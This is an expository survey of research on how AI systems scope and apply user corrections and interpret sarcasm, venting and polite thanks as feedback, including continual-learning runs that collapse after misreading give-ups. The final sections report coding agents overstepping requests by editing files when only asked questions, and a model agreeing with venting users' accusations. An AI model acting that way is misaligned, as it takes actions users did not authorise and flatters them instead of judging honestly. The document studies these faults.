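Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, write each correction as "if condition $c$, then consequence $q$". Suppose a classifier of restaurant reviews takes "The tacos were the bomb" for a complaint. A developer can add the patch "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". The new prediction is

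$$\text{Fix}(x) = g(x, c)\, I(x, q) + [1 - g(x, c)]\, f(x).$$

Here $g(x, c)$ is the estimated probability that the condition holds for the review, $I(x, q)$ is a prediction that takes the consequence into account, and $f(x)$ is the original prediction. The formula blends the two predictions rather than switching between two models as SERAC does. With several patches, the system uses only the one whose condition scores highest.

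Murty and colleagues tested patches such as "if food is good, then label is positive" on reviews that expressed different opinions of the food and the service. When a patch applied, the system gave the patch's label 79.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the original model and 55.7% when the researchers put the patch in the prompt. When the patch didn't apply, 99.4% of predictions stayed the same. Current models follow text in their prompts far better than this one did, so the comparison with prompting is mostly of historical interest.

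*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) has GPT-3 state how it understood each question as well as answer it. If a user asks for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 might answer "wood" and explain that it looked for a homophone. The user replies that "similar to" means similar in meaning, and the software saves this reply under the original question. When a later question is similar enough to a saved one, the software adds that saved question's feedback to the prompt.

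GPT-3 correctly interpreted 37% of questions about word relations without the memory and 98% with it. Filling the prompt with as much recent feedback as would fit reached 80%. However, the users were simulated, and there were only five kinds of question, so similar questions nearly always needed the same feedback.

### One correction, three prompts

Suppose a user whose boss is called Karen has told a model "no emojis in emails to my boss", and then asks for three messages. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumption that the model would put an emoji in 60% of such messages without the correction and in none with it.

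| Prompt | Gate | Emoji, switching at 0.5 | Emoji, blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write to Karen and ask for Thursday off." | 0.95 | 0% | 3% |
| "Email Anna about the party on Friday." | 0.03 | 60% | 58% |
| "Email my boss's assistant and ask when she's free." | 0.40 | 60% | 36% |

Both kinds of gate work well for Karen and Anna. The assistant is a harder case because he isn't the boss, but he may forward the message to her. A gate that switches at 0.5 doesn't apply the correction to his message. Blending produces an emoji about a third of the time, which makes little sense, since the user either minds an emoji in this message or doesn't. Blending suits a review classifier better, because a probability between "positive" and "negative" can express doubt. For the email, the software could ask the user, if the question would be less trouble than the likely mistakes.

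This gate needs information about who Karen is. A simpler gate measures how similar the prompt is to the stored text, usually by turning each into a list of numbers (an embedding) and comparing the lists. The message to the assistant shares "email" and "my boss" with the rule, while the message to Karen shares neither, so the one to the assistant would probably score higher. If so, any threshold low enough to admit the message to Karen would also admit the one to the assistant.

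MemPrompt decides when to reuse feedback by comparing the new prompt with the old one. Madaan and colleagues assume that similar questions need the same feedback, which isn't always true. "Email my boss about Friday" and "Email my sister about Friday" differ by one word, but a rule about emails to a boss applies only to the first.

Similarity search also misses corrections that do apply. In Madaan and colleagues' tests on ethical judgements, one situation involved filing a false time sheet and another involved telling one's parents that one is studying while at a party. Both are about lying to authority, but their wording has little in common. Madaan and colleagues trained a model to guess what feedback a new situation would need, then searched the memory for feedback similar to that guess. Accuracy rose from 38.5% with ordinary similarity search to 45.2%.

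Formatting rules are especially hard to find this way. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants "USD" next to amounts of money. The rule should apply to a question about a company called Beta Inc., but nothing in the company's name resembles the rule. Many everyday corrections, including "too long" and "no emojis", are also about format.

A better gate reads the correction and the prompt together. Mitchell and colleagues tried this in their fact-checking test, where fixed embeddings may not distinguish a claim of 105,000 deaths from one of 111,000. With both texts read together, 10% of out-of-scope answers changed instead of 25%, and success on in-scope claims rose from 79% to 86%. This took more computation because the classifier had to process every pair of edit and prompt. A current language model can do the same job if it is told to judge whether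 the correction applies. Lu and colleagues found that asking only whether a preference is relevant lets nearly everything through.

### Storing the condition with the correction

Recent systems often save when a correction applies along with its content. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a small model extracts each preference together with a condition. Up to ten preferences without a real condition, such as "always respond in Chinese", go into every prompt. Conditional ones, such as using type hints when coding, go through a search first.

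The system sorts preferences with a crude rule. It treats a preference as global if its condition contains a phrase such as "always" or "any task", or if the condition has fewer than three words and no domain-specific terms. "In emails to my boss" would count as conditional, but "at work" might count as global, and the preference would then also apply outside work.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful system for coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs. For each correction, a language model identifies the behaviour the user wants, its scope, its conditions and its exceptions. Instructions meant for one task don't become lasting rules, and later instructions from the user override stored ones. A rule can also be limited to a single project. This makes part of the gate's work trivial, because the software only has to check which project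 is open. But the limit is coarse, since a project for work correspondence would contain both Karen's emails and her assistant's.

If the scope of a correction remains unclear, TellOnce doesn't activate the rule. This avoids overgeneralization but guarantees undergeneralization until the user says more. TellOnce could instead ask the user about the scope. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a system that asks for more feedback, but it does so when its rules fail too often, not when the scope of a particular rule is unclear.

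TellOnce also checks the agent's work against its rules. Before it activates a check, it generates examples that follow the rule, examples that break it, and examples to which it doesn't apply. A separate language model call labels them without seeing the intended labels, and the check must give the right result on every example. The examples to which the rule doesn't apply resemble C3PO's near-scope prompts, but they test a written rule instead of training a model.

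In a test on 19 coding tasks with 29 preferences, six models followed an average of 31.6% of the preferences without any rules in the prompt. They followed 55.0% with all the rules and 54.0% with only the relevant ones. Adding scopes and checks raised compliance to 70.1%. Selecting the relevant rules therefore made little difference by itself, and the models often failed to follow rules they had been given. The main reason to have a gate is to reduce misapplication, but the test can't show whether selection did this because it counted only preferences that applied.

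Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system, forge_dc, attaches a trigger to each rule. It searches the record of a session for the point where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. In later sessions, it adds the rule to the prompt when the agent reaches a similar point. Formatting rules go in at the start instead, because a similarity search can't find them. The emoji rule would probably go in at the start too, so the model would have to work out whether the recipient is the boss.

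Forge_dc scored 95% for complying with corrections on 71 scenarios, while a system that retrieved raw excerpts from old sessions scored 55%. The researchers built both forge_dc and the test, and forge_dc differs from the simpler system in many ways, so the triggers may account for only part of the gap.

### Flat lists, headings and written policies

Deployed assistants may have no separate gate, which leaves the model to decide which saved notes apply. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, report that the software usually puts all the notes into the prompt as a flat list, whatever the conversation is about. They base this description partly on system prompts that outsiders extracted, and they name ChatGPT as an assistant that uses a variant of this design.

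They tested whether grouping the memories under headings would help. A language model sorted them into eleven areas of life, such as health, finance and employment, and in the more successful version it could add its own areas. Every memory stayed in the prompt. On the difficult cases that Pulipaka and colleagues used, the share of answers that misused a memory from an unrelated area fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models. DeepSeek V3.2 improved the most, from 69% to 55%. Failures to use a helpful memory also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%.

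A similarity threshold of 0.5 cut misuse much further, from 56.2% to 24.4%, but failures to use helpful memories rose to 71.3%. Pulipaka and colleagues had also found this trade-off. An instruction to ignore memories unless they were clearly necessary offered a better compromise, with 28.1% misuse and 31.6% failures. Adding headings to that instruction lowered the rates to 25.4% and 30.7%. Headings are easy to add and seem to do no harm, but the instruction had a larger effect on misuse.

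Headings work best when a memory and a request clearly belong to different areas. The emoji rule would probably go under employment, which could help the model ignore it when writing an email to Anna. The heading wouldn't help with the message to the boss's assistant, which also concerns employment.

A system can also give the model a written policy on which preferences to apply. Under the policy in *Reglos* (2026), a research system for personal memory, the model should use the user's own current preferences, drop those marked as no longer true, and not treat the preferences of friends or colleagues as the user's. The last rule covers an error that a topic filter would miss. For example, a note that Anna hates long emails is about emails, but it shouldn't shorten the user's emails to other people.

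*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) includes a prompt that makes the model label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress" before it answers, which makes the decision whether to use it visible. This might narrow the gap that Lu and colleagues found between choosing and writing, although a model could still label a preference correctly and then fail to follow the label.

### Cost and removal

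Training does most of its computation in advance, whereas a gate needs little preparation but adds computation to every request. In Mitchell and colleagues' question-answering test, SERAC added 5 milliseconds to the original model's 87, and each stored edit used about 3 kilobytes. In the fact-checking test, the classifier that reads both texts together raised the time per request from 7 to 19 milliseconds. Murty and colleagues' system checks every patch separately, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of patches.

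Writing a correction can also take less human work than labelling examples. On two of three datasets, Murty and colleagues needed more than 100 labelled examples for fine-tuning to match a handful of patches. On the third, which contained slang such as "bomb" and "suck", 16 examples were enough, but training on more examples made the model worse at sentences that used the same words literally, such as one about police finding a bomb in a restaurant. The patched system still labelled all of these sentences correctly. This is fairly direct evidence that a gate can prevent overgeneralization that training causes, although the model was small and only labelled reviews.

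Stored notes are easy to undo, as are adapters that hold a single correction, but there is no comparably simple way to remove one correction from weights trained on thousands. Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically training a copy of the model on the behaviour of the whole system, so that the memory doesn't grow without limit. That would save space, but the corrections trained into the copy would no longer be easy to undo.

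### Conflicts between corrections

SERAC and the patch system avoid clashes by using one correction at a time, which is too restrictive for ordinary feedback. If the user also wants her work emails short, an email to Karen should follow both rules, but these systems would apply only the one with the higher score. A prompt can include several notes at once, but the notes can contradict each other.

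Vahdat and Vaezipoor deal with contradictory feedback from different people. If two colleagues want revenue reported by different measures, forge_dc keeps both rules and uses the rule of whoever is asking. For a third person, it follows the majority, or applies neither rule if there is no majority. A developer who trains both corrections into shared weights can't separate them this way unless the prompt identifies the user.

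One person's corrections can also conflict. *EgoVeil* (2026), which concerns privacy preferences for video from wearable cameras, uses a language model to compare each new preference with the most similar stored ones. A repeated preference replaces the old one, and a conflicting one deactivates it. If the situations differ in a way that matters, the system keeps both. The same procedure could keep both instructions when a user bans emojis in emails to her boss and later asks for one in the boss's birthday card. Treating the second request as a change of mind would remove a rule she still wants.

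### When the gate is wrong

If a gate wrongly leaves out a correction, the model can't recover because it never receives the correction. The effect of wrongly including one depends on the design. SERAC hands the prompt to a model trained to apply the edit, so the mistake almost certainly reaches the user. When a system puts the correction in the prompt instead, the model can still ignore it, but Lu and colleagues' results suggest that models often fail to, even with a stricter prompt.

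Misapplying a correction can be worse than having no memory. *After the Fix* (2026) reports two tasks in which an agent reused a correction that had been right in an earlier task. In one, the stored lesson described a way of discounting future values as approved by the user, which led the agent to use the wrong convention. The agent could complete this task without any memory. In the other, the correction helped by directing the agent to a file of 2,500 rows. Without it, the agent had combined 4,900 rows.

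Murty and colleagues had the same problem when they patched a system that identifies married couples in text. Six of their seven patches lowered the system's score when used alone, in the worst case from 65.5 to 49.4, because the gate applied them to sentences that didn't meet their conditions. Using all seven together raised the score to 72.9. The gate's probabilities were too high, but it usually ranked the right patch above the wrong ones, so adding patches meant a better one was available to select. A user's first few corrections might therefore be the riskiest, because a gate like this has no better patch to select.

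The problem could be traced because the system records which patch it used. In a manual check of the cases where patching had changed the prediction, the chosen patch really applied in only 43%. With a model trained on the same corrections, a developer could see that an answer had changed but would have no record of which correction changed it.

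## Sarcasm, venting and polite thanks taken at face value

The methods described so far start from corrections that people meant more or less literally. But a developer who types "great, another broken build" isn't pleased, and a writer who types "just delete the whole thing, I give up" probably wants to keep her draft. A model that takes these words literally learns the wrong thing, however broadly or narrowly it applies them.

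A sarcastic speaker says the opposite of what they think. People who vent are releasing frustration, and they sometimes give orders they don't want anyone to carry out. Someone who says thanks to be polite acknowledges the effort without saying what they think of the result.

| Reaction | What a literal reader would do | Cues to the real meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Great, another broken build." | Count it as praise and reinforce the change that broke the build | Praise for something nobody wants, the word "another", a failed build in the log |
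| "Just delete the whole thing, I give up." | Delete the project | All-or-nothing wording, "I give up", hours of work in the files |
| "Thanks for trying, I'll look on my own." | Count it as praise and reinforce the failed attempt | Thanks for trying instead of for a result, a user who leaves to do the task herself |

None of these cues is conclusive. Some people who give up really do want the files gone.

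### Sarcasm as a mismatch

Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, turn a common definition of sarcasm into arithmetic. Let $M$ be how positive the words are when taken literally, and $E$ how positively people would normally judge the situation, both on a scale from −1 to 1. A remark may be sarcastic if $M$ and $E$ differ in sign, and the size of the mismatch is

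$$D = M - E.$$

For the broken build, $M$ might be 0.8 and $E$ might be −0.7, so $D$ is 1.5. Exaggeration, jokes and lies can also produce a large $D$, so a language model separately rates how well the remark fits a sarcastic intention.

Polite thanks after a failure produce the same mismatch, because the words are warm but the outcome is bad. A system that only needs to decide whether to learn from a reaction could therefore discard both sarcasm and polite thanks. The difficulty is that $E$ depends on the situation. Inoshita and Mizuno have a language model invent a plausible situation from the sentence alone. In a coding session, the build log may provide the real situation, but a system that has already detected the failed build hardly needs the developer's remark.

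### How well models detect sarcasm

*SEVADE* (2025) tested how well models detect sarcasm in four collections of forum comments, tweets and television dialogue. GPT-5, given no training examples, had an average accuracy of 72%, ranging from 70% to 75% across the collections. GPT-4o averaged 69%, and RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, averaged 71% after fine-tuning on each collection. The paper's own system, in which several copies of GPT-4o analyse the text and a small trained classifier decides, reached 78%. The system's most common error was to label sincere text as sarcastic, such as a blunt challenge in a debate about Newton.

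On three of the same collections, Inoshita and Mizuno measured 73% for the small GPT-4.1-mini and 75% for their own system. GPT-5 also averages 73% on those three. The two studies split the data differently, but the similar scores suggest that the texts may lack the information a reader needs. GPT-5's successors may do better.

*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a human annotator on a harder task. Four annotators sorted 690 utterances from television dialogue into seven types of sarcasm or none, and a fifth labelled them again independently. The researchers used macro-F1, which gives every type equal weight and combines how many cases of each type a model finds with how often it is right when it names that type. The best model, Gemini 2.5, scored 0.37, and the fifth annotator scored 0.67.

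The table gives the percentage of utterances labelled correctly for some of the categories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet either reasoned step by step or first named the emotions in the utterance and its context.

| Category | Claude, step by step | Claude, emotions first | Fifth annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding ("Sure, I'd love to stay late again") | 6 | 9 | 39 |
| Polite (insincere compliments) | 10 | 33 | 57 |
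| Deadpan | 33 | 50 | 55 |
| Raging | 25 | 42 | 71 |
| Not sarcastic | 91 | 66 | 95 |

Brooding sarcasm, which hides frustration behind politeness, was hard even for people, and it is a tone one might expect from a user after a third failed attempt. But these scores overstate the problem for feedback, because a model that confuses deadpan with polite sarcasm would still not count the remark as praise. The last row matters more, because when asked about emotions, the model did better on most of the sarcastic categories but mislabelled a third of the sincere utterances.

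### From isolated sentences to feedback

Sarcasm detectors have often had to judge sentences without context. *Attentional Multi-Reading Sarcasm Detection* (2018) noted that people struggle with this too, and that dialogue systems often missed their users' sarcasm. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, reports that most sarcasm datasets still come from social media and curated benchmarks, and that transferring a detector to a new kind of text remains hard. Some older datasets used hashtags such as #sarcasm as labels. People who post sarcasm for an audience may signal it more clearly than a tired developer does to a coding assistant, but the assistant has the earlier conversation as context.

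Benchmark accuracy is also a poor guide to the effect on training, which depends on how common sarcasm is and what the system does when it suspects it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages of apparent praise are sarcastic, and that a detector correctly classifies 72% of both the sarcastic and the sincere ones. It flags 36 sarcastic messages and 266 sincere ones. If the system ignores everything flagged, the sarcastic share of the praise it learns from falls from 5% to 2%, but it loses 28% of the sincere praise. If it instead treats flagged messages as complaints, it penalizes 266 good answers to catch 36 bad ones. A mediocre detector can therefore be useful for deciding when to learn nothing from a reaction, but it is a poor basis for treating praise as a complaint.

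Even a perfect sarcasm detector wouldn't identify what the sarcasm is aimed at. "Great, another broken build" may be about the assistant's code, a colleague's change or an unreliable test server. It is feedback on the assistant only in the first case.

### Venting

People use measurably different language when they vent than when they ask for advice. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared 178,858 Reddit posts by 14,040 people who had written in forums for both. When venting, they used more all-or-nothing language, by 0.66 standard deviations, and more words for distress and other negative feelings. When asking for advice, they wrote more tentatively and used more words about thinking. "Just delete the whole thing" fits the venting pattern, but these differences are averages over whole posts, and a single line has few words to judge by.

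The researchers then gave GPT-5.6 about 3,000 of the posts, leaving out any that contained words such as "vent" or "advice". Its replies to venting were more soothing than its replies to requests for advice. It also agreed more often with the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame when the writer was venting. This gap was 0.31 standard deviations, or 0.23 after adjusting for topic, length and mood.

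That agreement also takes venting at face value. Someone who writes "my colleague ruins everything" may only want sympathy, and a model that confirms the accusation treats an outburst as a considered judgement. Ratings might not reveal this, since untrained raters noticed only 60% of the cases in which two clinically trained raters had both found such agreement. The untrained raters also found replies in the style of a friend and of a therapist about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies agreed more.

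There seems to be little published evidence on how often models treat venting as an order or as a request for solutions. The research literature also seems to lack documented cases of an agent carrying out an order that its user typed in frustration. Gao and colleagues warn that a model might execute a sarcastic command, but they tested only whether models recognize and write sarcasm. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a judge model checks chatbot replies for unsolicited advice and for solutions offered before any acknowledgement of feelings. These criteria don't measure how common such faults are when a user only wants to complain.

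*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) contains prompts that could be adapted for a direct test. They make a simulated user angry at an agent after a failure or delay, at three levels from slightly displeased to unbearably angry. A researcher could add an order the user doesn't mean, such as "fine, cancel everything", and count how often the agent obeys.

Until someone measures this, the calculation from the section on scope gives a sensible default. Suppose wrongly deleting a project does 100 units of harm, wrongly leaving it does 1, and asking a question does 0.2. Asking is then the best choice when the agent is between 20% and 99.8% sure that the user means it. If the agent can move the files to a recoverable folder instead, a mistake does far less harm and the agent needs to ask far less often.

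An agent can't simply disregard angry messages either, because some contain real requests. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes frustrated users from ChatGPT logs. One complains, then asks, "can u analyze everything more carefully to find the pattern". Another says that the answer is A and that he will ask again, then adds "dont reply to this", which he presumably means literally.

### What thanks are evidence of

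The same paper describes thanks as a social move that often closes a successful exchange, which makes "thank you for your help" some evidence of success. But people also thank a shop assistant who has found nothing, so anyone interpreting the feedback needs to consider what the thanks are for and what the user does next.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) relies heavily on what developers do next when it labels their reactions to a coding assistant. "OK" counts as positive if the developer goes straight on to use the result, and as neutral if it stands alone or if a new task or a request for changes follows. This avoids treating every acknowledgement as praise, but it misses some satisfied users.

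Dissatisfaction may also barely show in what a user writes. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether its models could detect ChatGPT users' self-reported dissatisfaction from their next message, and they did only somewhat better than chance.

### A model that trains on its users' reactions

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model learns from such reactions for weeks. A small language model works through 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt. A judge decides which attempts to accept as lessons. Each night, the software fine-tunes a low-rank adapter on the new lessons and some recent ones, and the model starts the next day with the updated adapter. Kongsilp made 127 runs, the longest covering a simulated year.

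Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model searches for a product and buys it. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the purchase matches the request, averaged over 50 tasks that the model never trains on. The untrained model scored about 13, mainly because it bought something on only 19% of tasks. After two weeks of training on true successes, it bought something on 99% of tasks, but the quality of its purchases hardly changed. It mainly learned to finish purchases, so the results may not carry over to subtler skills.

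Kongsilp compared five judges. Four of them appear in the first experiment, along with runs in which the model didn't learn at all.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score, day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user gave, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | A review of its own steps | 27.0 |
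| The model, hearing the user | The same review with the user's words added | 23.1 |
| No learning | None | 14.2 |

When the model judged itself, it improved quickly and then declined. By day 7 it averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. In five year-long runs with the user's words, the average peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5. A single run that learned from true outcomes ended at 61. None of the four adapter designs prevented the decline.

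The comparison with runs judged by the true outcome isn't quite fair, because those runs had no retries. Under the other judges, a rejected attempt led to a retry, and a successful retry also produced a preference pair for DPO training. The difference in judges may therefore not explain the whole gap.

The fifth judge is a separate small model that reads the user's reaction. It receives the request, the user's words and the user's next move, but neither the attempt nor its outcome. It classifies the attempt as exactly right, acceptable, partly wrong, wrong or unclear, and the main model learns nothing from an unclear reaction. The small model stays fixed during a run, so the main model can't influence how strictly its attempts are judged.

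Version 1 of the reader was trained on satisfaction labels from one chat dataset. Its five runs with a simulated user who reacted plainly to the outcome averaged 39.7 on day 14, although each run had learned from at most seven lessons. But when Kongsilp tried version 1 on "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own", the reader took this as full praise, with confidence above 0.9.

### Polite give-ups

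For version 2, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, labelled real reactions from six public datasets. It also wrote 4,728 reactions of kinds rare in real data, including sarcasm, polite unhappiness and reluctant settling. The small reader then learned to reproduce the labels. Kongsilp set the reader's confidence threshold so that false accepts stayed at or below 3% on held-out reactions.

He then replaced the plain user with one who sometimes thanked the model and left, settled for a poor match or moved on without comment. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In those three runs, the model had almost stopped buying anything.

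Each of the three had trained that night on one to three conversations in which the shopper politely gave up and the reader mistook this for success. In one, the shopper had asked for men's loafers and the model had bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and said he would leave it for now. The reader gave this the highest score, with a confidence of 0.92.

A reader that seems accurate can easily make such mistakes on the first day. The untrained model bought nothing on about 80% of tasks, and Kongsilp had the user give up in about half of those cases, which makes roughly twelve give-ups in 30 tasks. On recorded reactions, version 2 later misread 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints, which would be about two out of twelve. The runs learned from at most six lessons on the first night, so one or two bad lessons could make up a large part of the training.

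The software made this worse by counting every step of an attempt separately, so a failed attempt with 15 steps had five times the weight of a purchase made in three. Kongsilp repeated the experiment, counting each lesson once and waiting for five new lessons before training. Two of five runs still ended between 0 and 3.

After a run had collapsed, the model could produce almost nothing but failures, and some users thanked it for those too. In the three collapsed runs, 96% to 100% of all lessons were failed attempts.

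### Asking first whether there is a verdict

Version 3 of the reader checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result and, if it is, rates how good the result was. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, settling for the result, silence and moving on without a word don't count as clear verdicts, so the model learns nothing from them.

The larger model again supplied the labels, and Kongsilp checked how it labeled 6,506 reactions that the same model had written. It labeled about half of the sarcastic reactions as approval, along with half of the politely unhappy ones, a quarter of the settling ones and 16% of the warm thanks for trying. Unconvincing writing may partly explain these results, since each reaction's intended meaning is only what the model was instructed to write. Still, the model that made these mistakes is more than 50 times the size of the reader, so a bigger reader may not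 solve the problem.

The reader learned from these flawed labels, and its two confidence thresholds were meant to keep the worst errors out of the lessons. To test this, Kongsilp had versions 2 and 3 read the same 2,622 recorded reactions. The share of give-ups and polite complaints read as success fell from 15.8% with version 2 to 1.0% with version 3. But the reader also recognized less of the real approval, with the share of plain acceptances read as success falling from 70% to 59%.

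Kongsilp built version 3 after seeing version 2 fail, and its labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the loafers reply. The test therefore shows that the change fixed a known fault, but it is weaker evidence that version 3 handles forms of politeness Kongsilp didn't anticipate.

Four of five new runs were between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after training on a single instance of giving up on the first night. Even a 1% error rate leaves some risk when one error can do this much damage.

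The four successful runs then declined steadily, to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, when they were no better than a model that judged itself. Their lessons were mostly sound, with only 2% to 10% failures. But clear approval was rare, so they had about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for runs that learned from true outcomes.

A shortage of lessons could explain the fading, though runs with version 1 had even fewer and didn't fade within their two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting a run with true outcomes to two lessons a day. If that run also faded, abstention would be depriving the model of lessons it needs.

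### How strongly failures predict the outcome

Kongsilp pooled 97 two-week runs on WebShop and compared the share of failed attempts among the lessons with the score on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean every increase in the share of failures came with a lower score. Without the runs judged by true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61.

This doesn't show that bad lessons caused the poor scores. A model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures, which raises the share of failures among its lessons. The correlation also comes largely from differences between judges. In runs where the model judged itself, the share of failures predicted the final score only weakly.

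The first night gives better evidence because all runs start from about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used a separate reader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed, though one that never learned anything ended at 6. An outside check would therefore be most valuable for the first few lessons.

### When the user is wrong about the result

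The shopper with the loafers knew that the model had bought nothing, but the reader misunderstood him. A reader can also understand the user correctly but accept a failure because the user wrongly believes the model succeeded.

Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a simulated customer service desk where an agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. In one conversation, the customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent failed to do so, but the customer thanked it and said that was everything. The reader, version 3, classified this as exactly right with a confidence of 0.99, which was a correct reading of the customer.

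Only about 20% of the conversations the reader accepted had succeeded, so 80% of the lessons were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. The reactions did express approval, so these weren't false accepts. The share of failures among the lessons depends heavily on the agent's success rate. Before any training, the reader accepted 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. At those rates, about 11% of the lessons would be failures for an agent that succeeds half the time, and about 70% for one that succeeds on 5% of tasks, as the smaller model did in retail.

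Over 30 days of learning from customers' thanks, the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Part of this decline had another cause, because runs that trained only on true successes also fell, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of what these runs trained on came from airline tasks, and the model improved at those while getting worse at telephone support, which it never practised. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where runs that trained on true successes ended at 35% and runs that learned from thanks ended at 2%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three runs of each kind and the tests were small.

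Interpreting the feedback more accurately would have helped the shopper but not the customer service agent. To avoid the agent's errors, a system has to check the result itself or learn only from cases where the user can check it. Developers who run the code they receive are well placed to do so. Under the rules in *The Verification Horizon*, an error message from the assistant's code counts as negative feedback even if the developer pastes it without comment.

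Kongsilp's users were all simulated, and real users may be more or less polite or check results more or less carefully. The models were very small, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may judge their own work better. Kongsilp is the sole author, and most conditions had only three to five runs, so the results need independent replication.

He suggests that models could learn from what users do as well as what they say. A returned pair of shoes or a second call about the same booking would reveal a failure the customer had missed. But this evidence might arrive weeks later, and by then the model would have trained on the customer's thanks many times.

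## Telling an evaluation from a question or a request

A model can correctly identify a comment's tone and still be unable to determine whether the comment calls for action. A developer who types "this function is too long" is clearly unhappy with it. She may want the agent to split it up now, or she may be thinking aloud about a cleanup next month.

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin argued that people use sentences to promise, warn and order as well as to state facts. Philosophers call these uses speech acts, and the same sentence can be used for more than one. For example, "The ice is thin" can be a report or a warning.

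John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), sorted speech acts partly by direction of fit, which is whether the words have to match the world or the world has to match the words. In an example he borrowed from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what the man puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But if butter is on both lists and margarine is in the basket, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should swap the margarine for butter.

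If "this function is too long" is only an evaluation, it describes the function and can be mistaken, and the model can disagree with it. If it is a request, the user isn't satisfied until the function is shorter. Searle grouped questions with requests because they also try to get the listener to do something, namely answer. For a coding agent, though, a question calls for a reply, while a request for a change usually calls for an edit.

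The grammatical form of a sentence doesn't settle whether it is an evaluation, a question or a request. In *Indirect Speech Acts* (1975), Searle discussed "Can you pass the salt?", which has the form of a question about the listener's ability. The listener can see that the speaker hardly needs to know the answer, and that being able to pass the salt is a condition for passing it, so the listener infers a request.

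### Four comments and their readings

| Comment | Possible reading | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| "This function is too long." | Evaluation only | Agrees, or explains why the function is long |
| | Request | Splits up the function |
| "Did you forget to add the index?" | Question | Checks and reports whether the index exists |
| | Complaint and request | Adds the index |
| "Could you label the y-axis?" | Question about ability | Answers yes |
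| | Request | Adds the label |
| "Node 20 is installed. How do I get into iOS?" | Information, then a question | Explains the steps for iOS |
| | Praise, then an order | Counts its last answer as a success and starts changing the project for iOS |

The y-axis comment is almost always a request. The meaning of the index comment depends on what the developer knows. If she has just looked through the database definition, she is probably complaining, but if she only noticed a slow query, she may be asking a question. In the last case, the assistant had asked which version of Node (a program for running JavaScript) the user had, so the user's first sentence is an answer, not praise.

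The comment about the function is the hardest case, and the threshold from the section on scope helps with it. Suppose undoing an unwanted edit is three times as much trouble as typing "yes, do it". The model should edit only if it is more than 75% sure the user wants an edit. Otherwise, it can say how it would split the function and offer to do so.

The earlier conversation often matters more than the wording. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, used three models to classify 380 prompts that ten developers wrote to a coding agent. To decide whether a prompt asked the agent to check its work, the models also read the agent's previous reply.

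### Agents that act on questions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent assumed that landscape was wrong and changed the slides to a 4:3 format, which it called portrait. The developer then explained that he wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape, so the agent's edit had to be undone, and he still didn't know what was odd about slide 2.

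Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against something the agent did. In 10.2% of these episodes, the agent had gone beyond the request. In one recurring pattern, the agent treated a question or a request for an explanation as permission to change code. In another, the agent was given a narrow task and added things nobody had asked for. They don't report how common each pattern was, and they couldn't count developers who undid an edit without mentioning it.

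Acting on a question is sometimes right. Another developer in the same data asked "could we paginate?", and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. In his next message, the developer asked how to get to the next page. He apparently minded that the agent had built the wrong thing, but not that it had treated his question as a request.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured how often coding agents respond to questions by changing files. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model play the user for up to three more exchanges. In one scenario, this simulated user asked questions such as how to deploy the application or why some code was slow, but never asked for a change. A judge model checked whether the agent had edited, created or deleted any files. Kimi K3 did so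 in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

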